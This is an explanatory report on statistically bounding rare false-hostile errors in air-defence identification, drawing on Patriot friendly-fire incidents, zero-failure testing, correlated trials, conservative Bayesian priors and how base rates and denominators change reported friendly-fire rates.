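# Estimating the rate of rare, catastrophic misidentifications when tests cannot match the field

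## The quantity to be estimated, and why friendly fire is a good test case

Combat identification means deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile or neutral, accurately enough to decide whether to fire on it. Air-defence crews do this constantly in wartime, mostly with aircraft from their own side, and they nearly always get it right. A mistake may lead them to shoot down a civilian airliner or to attack their own or allied forces, which is called friendly fire or, by military writers, fratricide.

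An air-defence system that never mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy in testing may still shoot down friendly aircraft in a war. If the test included only a few hundred aircraft, a system that misidentifies one friendly aircraft in 10,000 would very probably pass without a mistake, but wars involve far more flights. In its study of the Patriot missile system, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in that time, and Patriot crews shot down two of them. The number of friendly aircraft a system will shoot down depends on how often it errs in each kind of situation and how often each kind of situation comes up.

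### From a radar track to a decision to fire

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), written for the US Congress after the 1991 Gulf War, divides an attack into detection, classification, a decision to attack and the attack itself. For a missile battery, detection produces a track, which is a run of radar returns that the software attributes to a single moving object. The software compares the track's height, speed and heading with stored criteria for each kind of threat. An object that descends fast towards the radar fits the profile of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. A friendly jet coming in to land can also fit this profile. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile in 2003.

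Further evidence usually comes from IFF (identification friend or foe). The battery transmits a coded radio query, and the transponder on a friendly aircraft should send back the right coded answer. A valid reply is good reason to think the aircraft is friendly, but an aircraft that doesn't reply remains unidentified, since it may be an enemy, a neutral aircraft or a friend with a broken transponder. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes Mode 5, the newer encrypted version of IFF, as one component of the identification process on Patriot batteries, Aegis warships and AWACS radar planes.

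A crew needs further evidence to reclassify an aircraft from "unknown" to "hostile". Some radars can recognise a jet engine from the way its spinning blades shift the reflected signal. This identifies only the engine, and the Office of Technology Assessment points out that the civilian Boeing 757 and the military C-17 transport use the same one. Data links from other radars may show where the aircraft took off. That is strong evidence as long as the track stays unbroken, but the track breaks if the aircraft flies behind a mountain or too close to another aircraft for the radar to tell them apart.

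Rules of engagement, the standing instructions on when a crew may fire, determine what to do about an object that remains ambiguous. Navy fighters defending an aircraft carrier treat an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can show otherwise, because a single attacker that gets through can do enormous damage. Fighters defending a wide area assume that an unknown aircraft might be friendly, because further layers of defence behind them can catch what they let pass. So identical equipment can have different error rates under different orders. U.S. Air Force doctrine treats the right of self-defence as inherent in all rules of engagement, so even under strict rules, a crew that believes a missile is coming at it may be free to fire when it otherwise would not be.

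The crew's state of mind also affects the error rate. In training exercises, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, air-defence gunners who had just come under attack from "hostile" aircraft were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile, although nobody had taught them to. An error rate therefore describes the whole chain in a particular situation, not just the radar or the software.

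The chain can also stop at several points. In the 1991 war an American tank unit destroyed two Iraqi tanks and, minutes later, detected two more armoured vehicles moving in the same direction. The unit had confirmed by radio that all friendly forces in the area were behind it. One gunner noticed on his thermal sight the hot wheels typical of US infantry fighting vehicles, and called out to hold fire. The vehicles turned out to be American scouts. An event like this, which goes part of the way to a catastrophic error and stops, is a near miss. Several safeguards together give less protection than they seem to if they have a common cause of failure, which is one condition that makes several of them likely to fail together, such as an electrical fault that disables both an aircraft's transponder and its radio.

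### Two kinds of error

An evaluator wants to bound the rate of false-hostile errors, the catastrophic mistake of classifying a friendly or civilian object as a threat. The opposite mistake, classifying a real threat as harmless, is called a missed threat. With a given set of sensors, stricter rules about firing reduce false-hostile errors but increase missed threats.

The Office of Technology Assessment drew the trade-off as a pair of curves. As precautions tighten, losses to friendly fire fall and losses to the enemy rise, and total losses are lowest at an intermediate level of precaution. The axes have no numbers, and the best level presumably differs from war to war. The National Academies' *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005) restated the idea twelve years later as an optimal level of measures against friendly fire.

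That point is hard to locate even in hindsight. US forces lost no aircraft to friendly fire in 1991 because their rules were very restrictive, which they could accept because they had won control of the air so quickly. Critics alleged that the same rules had let an Iraqi fighter escape, and that it later shot down a US jet. The Department of Defense was not certain, but believed that a surface-to-air missile had shot down the jet. Whoever was right, a false-hostile rate means little without the missed-threat rate, because a system that never fired would never hit a friendly aircraft.

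### Exposure times error rate

Counting errors requires a unit. A demand is one occasion on which the system must classify an object, and it is the thing a tester counts. Exposure is the number of occasions on which an error could occur, which an evaluator may reckon in sorties flown, in friendly tracks observed or in some other unit. Demands come in classes, such as aircraft with a working transponder and aircraft without one, and the error rate can differ enormously between classes. The expected number of misidentifications is the exposure in each class times the error rate in that class, summed over all the classes:

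expected misidentifications = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … + nₖpₖ

Here n₁ is the number of demands in class 1, p₁ is the probability that a demand in that class ends in a false-hostile error, and so on for all k classes. The sum is the expected number of errors, and it holds even when errors cluster, because expectations add whether or not the events are independent. Clustering does affect how far the actual count may stray from that average. To get the expected number of aircraft lost, one multiplies each term by the chance that the crew fires on the misidentified object and the chance that the missile brings it down.

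An error rate must use the same unit as the count it is multiplied by. An error rate of one in 10,000 flights, over 41,000 flights, gives about four misidentifications. But the Defense Science Board also estimated that, with 60 Patriot fire units deployed, there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. If crews had observed each flight 100 times, the same four errors would be about one per million observations, which makes the same system sound a hundred times safer.

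The operational profile describes how often each class of demand occurs in real use. It includes the base rate, which is the share of objects met in operation that are truly hostile. The test profile describes how often each class occurs in the tests. Much of the difficulty of estimating rare errors comes from the gap between the two profiles, as a made-up example shows.

Imagine a war with 40,000 friendly flights. In 39,600 of them the transponder answers, and the error rate is one in a million. In the other 400 the transponder is silent, and the error rate is one in 100. The formula gives 0.04 expected errors among the aircraft that answer and 4 among the silent ones. Now run three different tests of this system, treating each track as independent of the others:

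| Test | Answering tracks | Silent tracks | Expected errors in the test | Chance of a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with the field's own mix | 990 | 10 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Ten times larger, silent tracks scarce | 9,999 | 1 | 0.02 | 98% |
| A hundred times larger, no silent tracks | 100,000 | 0 | 0.10 | 90% |

Each of these tests would probably record no misidentifications, yet about four would still occur in the war. The small test has the right proportions but too few trials. The test with 10,000 tracks has the wrong mix and is even more likely than the small one to miss the problem. The largest test contains no silent aircraft, the dangerous class, so testers would learn nothing about them however long they ran it.

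The standard remedy for a shortage of trials is to report an upper confidence bound instead of the observed error rate of zero. The bound is the largest error rate compatible with the test results at a stated confidence, such as 95%. If the true rate were any higher, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. But a bound on the overall error rate applies to the mix of demands in the test and may not hold for a different mix. For a class that the test left out, the data alone cannot rule out any error rate, even 100%.

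These faults occur in practice. DOT&E's account of Patriot flight tests lists successful intercepts of all nine targets: five short-range ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles and one fixed-wing aircraft. The sample was small, and every target was there to be destroyed, which is sensible for testing interception but provides almost no evidence about false-hostile errors. Training before the 1991 war had a skewed mix of conditions. The Office of Technology Assessment found that most of the ground friendly fire in that war happened at night, while tank simulators reproduced daytime conditions much better. Most computerised combat models of the period left out friendly fire altogether. They gave both sides perfect information, so no number of runs could have produced a case.

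### What the record of friendly fire is worth

Friendly fire is a useful test case because some public data exist for both halves of the formula. A lost aircraft is hard to overlook. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), a standing instruction to US forces, requires the theatre commander to convene a legal investigation of every incident that meets the definition of friendly fire, partly for public disclosure. Some findings become public. Abraham (2026), in *Why Modern Militaries Still Struggle with Friendly Fire*, mentions official inquiries into several cases since 1991, including one into a US Navy fighter that the Navy's own forces shot down in December 2024. The Navy published its report a year later. Exposure figures are rougher. The 41,000 flights of 2003 include all coalition flights, and it is unclear how many passed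 within reach of a Patriot battery.

The record has large gaps, though. The Defense Science Board published only a summary of its Patriot study and kept the full report classified. According to the summary, there is often too little data to determine the exact causes of failure. US forces also conduct a separate safety investigation to prevent a recurrence. Its investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, which gives them the best chance of hearing a frank account. But their findings on causes are privileged, which restricts their release and makes them the findings outsiders are least likely to read.

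Incidents are also so few, with two aircraft lost in one war and a handful in another, that one more or less changes the estimated rate a good deal. On the ground, even the counts have been unreliable. Military writers long used 2% as the share of casualties due to friendly fire, but the Office of Technology Assessment cites a review of medical records from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam that put it at 12% or more wherever good data existed. In 1991, friendly fire caused 35 of 148 US combat deaths, or 24%. Some of that apparent increase came from better detection. Only US tanks fired depleted-uranium shells, which left a traceable residue on whatever they hit.

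The institutions that investigate also have a stake in the result. In May 2004 the American and British governments both gave their findings on the Tornado. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators attributed the misidentification to a transponder failure on the aircraft and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing rules. British investigators also suspected the transponder, but according to FlightGlobal their report listed Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training as key factors. In the formula, the American explanation mainly concerns exposure (a friendly aircraft had gone silent), while much of the British one concerns the error rate (what the battery did with a silent aircraft). The two explanations call for different remedies, and analysts who had read only one would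 model the accident differently depending on which it was.

On 6 December 2026, two days after the US lost an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" (Associated Press, *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'*, 2026). The military's finding that another American aircraft was responsible is still preliminary, and a full investigation is under way (Pitas and Lang, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Parnell defined the new term as the engagement of US or allied forces by friendly units, so it does not cover an airliner that a crew shoots down by mistake. This report uses "friendly fire" because nearly all the literature does. It uses "false-hostile error" for the wrong classification of friends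 or civilians as hostile, whether or not anyone then fires.

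## What tests without a failure can prove

Suppose testers show an identification system N friendly aircraft and it classifies none of them as hostile. Its true error rate is presumably still above zero, so the useful question is how high the rate could be, given this result.

### The rule of three

Let q be the probability of a false-hostile error on one trial. If q stays the same throughout and the trials are independent, the system gets one trial right with probability 1 − q and all N right with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. The larger q is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The upper confidence bound is the value of q at which the chance of a clean result has dropped to some small number α:

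(1 − q)ᴺ = α

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − q) = ln α, and for small q, ln(1 − q) is almost exactly −q. So

q ≈ ln(1/α) / N

The natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996, so the 95% bound is about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/N. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, use the same approximation and show that it is conservative because it slightly overstates the bound.

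| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more failure-free trials, while lowering the bound on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many. Very small tests leave a high failure rate possible. For example, after the Patriot's nine successful intercepts in nine attempts, we can only be 95% confident that the rate of failed intercepts is below 28%.

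*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that the 95% describes the test. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test, which the formula leaves out.

The computer-based primary protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station shuts down the reactor when a measurement such as temperature or pressure leaves the safe range. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, engineers put the system through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim that it fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. By the formula, 5,000 demands without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 1,670 at 95% confidence and 1 in 1,090 at 99%, so the test was just large enough to support the claim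 at 99%.

Reactor protection suits this method unusually well. IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, allows the calculation only if the tests have the same mix of demands as real operation, the trials are independent, the testers can detect every failure, and there are more than 100 trials with no failures. A reactor protection system normally resets after each shutdown, so one trial doesn't affect the next. Failures are easy to detect because every simulated demand should shut the reactor down. Slides from EDF Energy (2024) show that British nuclear engineers still use the method under these conditions.

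An air-defence battery is harder to assess and needs a different bound, because it doesn't reset between aircraft and its mix of demands changes from war to war. The Sizewell tests looked for failures to act, which correspond to missed threats. A test for false-hostile errors has to count different demands, namely friendly and civilian aircraft, which should trigger no action.

### What one failure does

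With one error in N trials, the bound is the value of q at which the chance of seeing one error or none falls to α:

(1 − q)ᴺ + Nq(1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹ = α

If one error occurs, the 95% bound rises from about 3/N to about 4.74/N. For a test of 3,000 trials, that is a rise from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 630. To support the original claim despite the error, the testers would have had to plan about 4,740 trials.

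Testers have to set the stopping rule in advance, though, rather than add the extra trials after an error occurs. Suppose they stop at 2,995 trials if there are no errors, and otherwise continue to 4,742 and pass the system if it makes no second error. A system with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing is about 7.6% instead of 5%.

When software fails a test in nuclear work, the usual response is to correct it and restart the test from zero. This assumes that the repair worked and did no other damage. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a more cautious rule, proposed by Littlewood and Wright in 1997, of counting the failure and assuming that the repair changed nothing. In the paper's example, an assessor who starts out treating every failure rate from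 0 to 1 as equally likely wants to claim a 99% probability that the next 46 demands will all succeed. The claim requires 4,602 demands if none fails, or 9,229 if one does. If the failure comes on the 100th demand, restarting requires another 4,602 demands, while the cautious rule requires another 9,129.

### Why very low rates are out of reach

In the early 1990s two pairs of researchers argued that testing could never establish the reliability required of the most critical software. One pair, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, took as their example a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, 1993). Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for one copy to fail, or 114 years for the first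 failure among 10,000 copies running side by side.

Butler and Finelli also considered a way around this, which was to extrapolate from how software improves as programmers remove its bugs. They took failure data from six programs in an earlier experiment and fitted a line to the logarithm of each program's failure rate. For one program, the line reached the required rate only after 23 bugs had been removed, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that progress slows because testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first. The remaining bugs are harder to find, and removing each one lowers the failure rate less. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

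Redundancy offers another way to justify a failure rate too low to measure directly. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each answer, and each is wrong once in a million times. If they fail independently, two of them will be wrong together about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that a test can easily miss this dependence. If programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours fail together once in 10 million hours, testers could watch for 100 years and probably never see it happen, although the joint failure rate would be a thousand times what independence predicts.

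Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a clean record predicts. For an observer who knows nothing else about a system, the probability that it runs for a further time t after running without failure for time t₀ is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A battery that had made no errors over one war's worth of friendly flights would have only an even chance of making none in another war of the same size. To be confident about the next war, testers would need many times more friendly flights than that war would involve.

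By the rule of three, testers need about 3n/e trials without a misidentification to show with 95% confidence that a war with n friendly flights will average no more than e misidentifications. For the 41,000 coalition flights of the Iraq war, showing an average of no more than one misidentification would take 123,000 trials. Showing an average of no more than one in ten such wars would take 1.2 million, which is 30 times as many flights as the war had and more than any air force will stage for a test.

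Butler and Finelli allowed that computer trials might make enough testing possible for some systems. Their hopeless figures apply to software such as flight controls, which handles ten or more inputs a second and can't run much faster in a test than in use. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their one-in-a-billion target takes only 1.3 years. Testing an identification system could also be feasible, since 3 million simulated tracks at a tenth of a second each would take about three and a half days.

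Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that faster computers had made very long tests feasible. Doubts about the test equipment, and about the check that decides whether each answer is right, now limited confidence in the results. They also denied having set a fixed limit such as 1 in 10,000, though others often attributed one to them. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence is practical to collect. The targets had also become stricter. The protection system at Sizewell B needed a failure rate of 1 in 10 million demands, and the one for a newer British reactor design needed 1 in a billion. The 5,000 simulated demands on Sizewell's primary system could not demonstrate rates that low by themselves.

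I find the infeasibility argument convincing about what testing alone can do.

It is less informative about what an assessor may conclude from a test combined with other knowledge, and the main reply to it starts there. The figures above also assume an honest count of trials, and trials are easy to miscount.

### Trials that are not independent

A radar observes the same aircraft repeatedly. If a battery misreads a jet's transponder code on one sweep, it will probably misread the code on the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists further reasons why failures cluster. One failure may corrupt the software's internal state, or the surroundings may become steadily more stressful. Human failures can cluster for similar reasons, as when gunners expect a second attack after a first.

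In their paper on independence, Salako and Zhao use a simple model of clustering with two numbers. One is the overall error rate x, and the other is λ, the probability that an error on one trial leads to an error on the next. The chance of n clean trials is

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

When λ equals x, the trials are independent and this reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. Take a system that errs once in 1,000 trials and test it 3,000 times:

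| Chance that one error follows another (λ) | Chance of a clean test |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 5% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 74% |
| 0.99 | 97% |

With λ at 0.9, errors come in runs of ten on average, and 3,000 trials provide about as much evidence as 300 independent ones. The true 95% bound is close to 1 in 100, ten times the bound given by the rule of three. In the extreme case where λ is 1, the chance of seeing no errors is 1 − x however long the test runs, so a system that is wrong 10% of the time would pass 90% of the time.

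A cautious evaluator can count aircraft instead of observations. If the 3,000 trials consisted of 100 observations of each of 30 aircraft, the safe value of N is 30, and the bound is nearly 1 in 10. Even 30 may be too many if all the aircraft flew on the same day with the same codes loaded.

### Thresholds chosen after the test

Many classifiers produce a score, which a threshold turns into a decision. In *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) propose choosing the threshold after the test. They apply this to software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills, where passing a child as an adult is a serious error and stopping an adult is only a nuisance. They run the software on photographs of minors and set the threshold just above the highest age it estimates, so the classifier necessarily makes no serious errors on the test set. They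 warn that this can make a system look more reliable than it would if the threshold were fixed before the test.

If a single threshold is chosen after the test so that no sample is misidentified, and the N samples are independent, the chance that the true error rate exceeds q is still (1 − q)ᴺ. But no classifier can fail such a test, however bad it is, and the threshold has no margin beyond the worst case in the sample.

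The arithmetic no longer holds when testers tune more than one setting. Suppose they split 3,000 friendly tracks evenly among ten kinds of weather and set a separate threshold for each. The expected error rate on new tracks rises from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 300, and the 95% bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 190. The system still classifies all 3,000 test tracks correctly. Testing it on tracks that were not used to set the thresholds would reveal the higher error rate.

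Setting a threshold strict enough to avoid every error of one kind in a test can increase errors of the other kind. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues compared two neural-network methods for estimating age from photographs, using estimates from the published logs of an earlier study that had trained each method three times from different random starting points. When the threshold had to reject all 60 minors in a test set, one method correctly passed between 51% and 59% of adults. When it had to reject all 1,550 minors in a larger set, the same method passed between 5% and 21%. For an air-defence battery, a threshold strict enough to clear every friendly aircraft in a large test could let through many enemy aircraft.

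A single bad record can also dominate the result. In one test, people estimated ages from 215 photographs of people recorded as children. Their estimates for one face averaged about 43, which would have forced the threshold up to 43. Somebody had evidently recorded a man's age as 6 by mistake. Without him, the threshold would have been 29. Removing that record was plainly right, but testers who are allowed to remove awkward cases after seeing the results can make almost any system pass.

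### Starting from a partial prior

The main reply to the infeasibility argument is that assessors always know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them express that knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible error rates before the test. The test results are then used to update the prior to a posterior, the probabilities after the test. But a full prior assigns a probability to every range of error rates, and no assessor has grounds for so much detail. The details an assessor fills in for convenience can determine the answer.

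Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 80% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 100,000". Many priors fit that statement, and the method searches them all for the one that gives the least favourable posterior. Salako and Zhao credit Bishop and colleagues with introducing the idea in 2011.

For a clean test, the worst prior has a simple form. Call the assessor's confidence θ, the rate it refers to ε, and the higher rate that the system must not exceed b. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, because among the good rates that is the one a clean test supports least. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b, because among the unacceptable rates that is the one most likely to survive the test. After n clean trials, the lowest possible confidence that the rate is within b is

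θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Suppose the limit b is 1 in 10,000 and ε is 1 in 100,000. The table shows the results for two assessors, one who starts out 80% confident and one who starts out 20% confident. The last column gives the ordinary confidence level from the zero-failure formula. It measures something different, but it shows how long the test would have to be without a prior.

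| Clean trials | Worst case, starting at 80% | Worst case, starting at 20% | Zero-failure formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 38% | 63% |
| 17,300 | 95% | 54% | 82% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 79% | 95% |

The prior cuts the number of clean trials needed for 95% confidence from about 30,000 to 17,300, a real reduction but still the same order of magnitude. The size of the reduction depends on the gap between ε and b. If the assessor were 80% confident only that the rate was below 9 in 100,000, just under the limit, reaching 95% would take about 156,000 clean trials, because it is hard to distinguish two such close rates by testing.

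A single error reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, because the statement "80% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000" is compatible with an 80% chance that the system is perfect, and an error disproves perfection. An assessor can prevent this by assuming a minimum error rate, such as one in a million trials. With that minimum, one error in 17,300 trials lowers the confidence from 95% to 18%, and returning to 95% takes about 62,000 trials in total with no second error.

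Salako and Zhao found that when an assessor doubts that trials are independent, a long test without errors can eventually lower the assessor's confidence. In a simplified version of the example, the assessor who starts at 80% assigns a 1% probability to the rate being just above the limit and errors coming in one unbroken run. Confidence climbs to nearly 98% after about 50,000 error-free trials, then falls back to 80% by 300,000. By then even a good system with a rate of 1 in 100,000 should have made about three errors, so the absence of any starts to suggest that the test cannot trigger them.

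Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper extends the method. Their assessor can state probabilities for any number of ranges of error rates, and the test may include any number of failures. They derive the worst-case probability that the next m demands will all succeed. The number of test demands needed can depend heavily on the details of the prior that the assessor leaves unstated. In the example with 46 future demands, the assessor who treated all rates as equally likely needed 4,602 demands without a failure. An assessor who states only two probabilities from that prior, that the rate is below 1 in a million and that it is below 1 in 10,000, needs 46,861. If the test includes one failure, the figures rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

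If the higher of those two points lies above about 1 in 4,600, then after one failure no amount of further testing can support the claim, because later successes can never show the rate to be lower than that point. Salako and Muhammad regard this as a correct result, since it shows that the evidence was too weak to support the claim. They also acknowledge that the stated beliefs will strongly influence the answer for extremely low error rates, and that researchers still need to find cases where such beliefs are justified.

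### What could justify the prior

For an identification system, the most obvious support is the record of earlier systems. If n similar products have all met the target, and the assessor knew nothing else beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will meet it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Three successes out of three would give 4/5, the 80% in the example.

But someone would have to know that those three systems had error rates below 1 in 100,000. Showing that by testing would take about 300,000 clean trials for each system, ten times as many as the test that the prior was supposed to shorten. Wartime use could supply the data if the field logs were detailed enough to show errors that did not end in a shootdown. Public data on Patriot suggest a higher error rate. Two aircraft were lost in about 41,000 flights, or about 1 in 20,000, and many of those flights may never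 have come within reach of a battery, which would make the rate among those that did even higher.

The earlier systems also have to be similar in the ways that matter, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. Similarity is especially hard to judge when a neural network is retrained. In the age-estimation tests, the same method trained on the same data from three random starting points gave thresholds that passed 5%, 13% and 21% of adults, so a good record for one trained version is limited evidence about the next.

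Mathematical proof can support a stronger belief about a narrower claim. Engineers might prove that the software never labels a track hostile after receiving a valid IFF reply. If the proof is sound and the program matches its formal description, this would completely remove one source of error, but it would not cover a friendly aircraft whose transponder is silent. Good development practice provides even weaker support because, as Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011, the industry had collected little hard evidence of how much its recommended practices improve the chances of success.

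The method cannot detect a wrong prior. Suppose the developers persuade an assessor to start at 80% confidence when the evidence justified only 20%. After 17,300 clean trials, the assessor reports 95% confidence, but the justified figure is 54%. A system that errs once in 10,000 trials would pass this shortened test 18% of the time, compared with 5% for the full test of 30,000. The method is "conservative" only about the parts of the prior that the assessor left open. An evaluator given such a result should ask for it to be recalculated with a much lower starting confidence, and ask who supplied the original figure.

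## How the base rate changes the number of errors

A false-hostile rate of one in a million is lower than most tests could ever demonstrate. A Patriot force with that rate could still have been expected to misidentify two or three friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board did not show how it arrived at millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, but the simplest way is to suppose that each of the 60 or so Patriot fire units could have observed each of the 41,000 coalition flights once:

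41,000 × 60 = 2,460,000

At one error per million observations, the expected number of false-hostile errors is about 2.5. If the errors were independent, the chance of finishing the war without one would be 8.5%. The rate would have to be about 1 in 25 million for the expected number to fall to one error in ten such wars.

Patriot crews engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 30 days that the board reviewed. The board described the ratio of friends to enemies as 4,000 to 1 (dividing 41,000 by nine gives nearly 4,600). Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles and to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, so almost everything flying near a battery was something it should not have shot at.

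### One record, three rates

Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft. How bad that record looks depends on what one divides it by:

| Denominator | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 11 engagements by US Patriot units | 18% | 2% to 52% |
| 41,000 coalition flights | 4.9 per 100,000 | 0.6 to 18 per 100,000 |
| 2.46 million possible observations | 0.8 per million | 0.1 to 2.9 per million |

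Two or more losses would have had a 2.5% chance of occurring at the lower end of each interval, and two or fewer would have had a 2.5% chance at the upper end. The intervals are wide because they are based on only two losses, and they would be wider if those losses shared a cause.

The US Army used the first rate. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that the "unacceptable" 18% led the general in charge of air-defence training to ask for an inquiry into how crews were working with the system. The 18% is an estimate of how likely a target is to be a friend when a Patriot crew fires. This is a reasonable thing to measure, but it depends on how many missiles the enemy launches. If Iraq had launched 90 missiles instead of nine, and the crews had engaged all of them and made the same two mistakes, the rate would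 have been 2 in 92, or about 2%. If Iraq had launched none and the crews had made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been 100%, although the danger to friendly aircraft would have been the same in all three cases.

The 18% also combines two labels. According to Hawley, Patriot classified the British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. All nine correct engagements were of ballistic missiles. So among the 11 engagements, the label "ballistic missile" was correct in nine of ten cases, and the label "anti-radiation missile" was wrong the only time a crew acted on it. One case can't establish a rate, but it is a reason not to apply the 18% to both labels.

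Dividing by the number of flights gives the risk to an aircrew on one mission, about 1 in 20,000. An air commander deciding whether to fly near the batteries would want this figure. The risk depends on the number of batteries and the flight routes. If twice as many batteries had covered the same routes, the risk per flight would have roughly doubled, even with the same equipment and crews.

The rate per observation comes closest to describing the system itself, and an evaluator could multiply it by the exposure expected in another war. But its denominator is the least certain of the three. Many flights may never have come within reach of a battery. If only a tenth of the possible observations took place, the rate was about 8 per million instead of 0.8. The interval in the table doesn't include this uncertainty.

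Reports of recent incidents often give no denominator. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E jets on 1 March 2026, but it doesn't give the number of flights or engagements. The numerator is also debatable, since the three losses may be three errors or a single error that covered a whole formation. For the F-16 lost in December, Frank's *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down* reports that officials had not disclosed whether anyone fired a weapon.

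### Friendly fire as a share of casualties

The best-known statistic on friendly fire, its share of casualties, has a similar problem. If friendly fire causes F casualties and the enemy causes E, the share is

F / (F + E)

The share of combat deaths caused by friendly fire rises when friendly fire kills more people, but also when the enemy kills fewer. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 Americans and other combat causes killed 113, so friendly fire's share was 24%, a figure that caused great alarm. If the enemy had killed 1,715 Americans, the same 35 deaths would have been 2% of the total. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that in the limiting case, where only Americans are shooting, only friendly fire can kill Americans. It concluded that by any absolute measure friendly fire was no worse in 1991 than in earlier wars.

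The older figure of 2% was usually attributed to Shrader's *Amicicide* (1982), a US Army study of 269 incidents, most of them from the Second World War. A collection of incidents doesn't include total casualties, so it can't by itself show what share friendly fire caused. To estimate that share, Shrader had only fragmentary data, such as a French general's allegation that his own side's artillery had caused 75,000 of nearly five million French casualties in the First World War, and a survey in which two of the first hundred men wounded in Korea were victims of friendly fire. He warned that speculating from such data was likely to mislead. He concluded that friendly fire seemed to cause "something less than 2 percent of all casualties", then applied 2% to America's 774,000 casualties in the Second World War to get 15,480 victims, a far more precise number than his evidence could support.

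The medical records that contradict the 2% came from much closer investigation. James Hopkins, a doctor with an American battalion in the Pacific, examined the wounded and interviewed soldiers after each action. By the Army's later definition, friendly fire caused 13% of the deaths and 14% of the wounds in his records. By his own definition, which included accidents with weapons, the figures were 16% and 19%. The Dupuy Institute's *A Friendly Fire Discussion* (2025) quotes the historian Dermot Rooney on a Canadian study of Operation Veritable, an Allied offensive in Germany in 1945. The study attributed 7% to 21% of Allied casualties to friendly artillery alone.

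So the apparent jump from 2% to 24% combined an undercount in earlier wars with unusually low losses to the enemy in 1991. A low share is just as hard to interpret. The US Army counted 24 friendly-fire deaths among 3,059 soldiers killed in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, or 0.78%, and experts told Salon they found the figures suspect (*Is the Army lying about friendly fire deaths?*, 2009). The low share might reflect better prevention, heavy losses from other causes or poor reporting, and the ratio alone doesn't show which.

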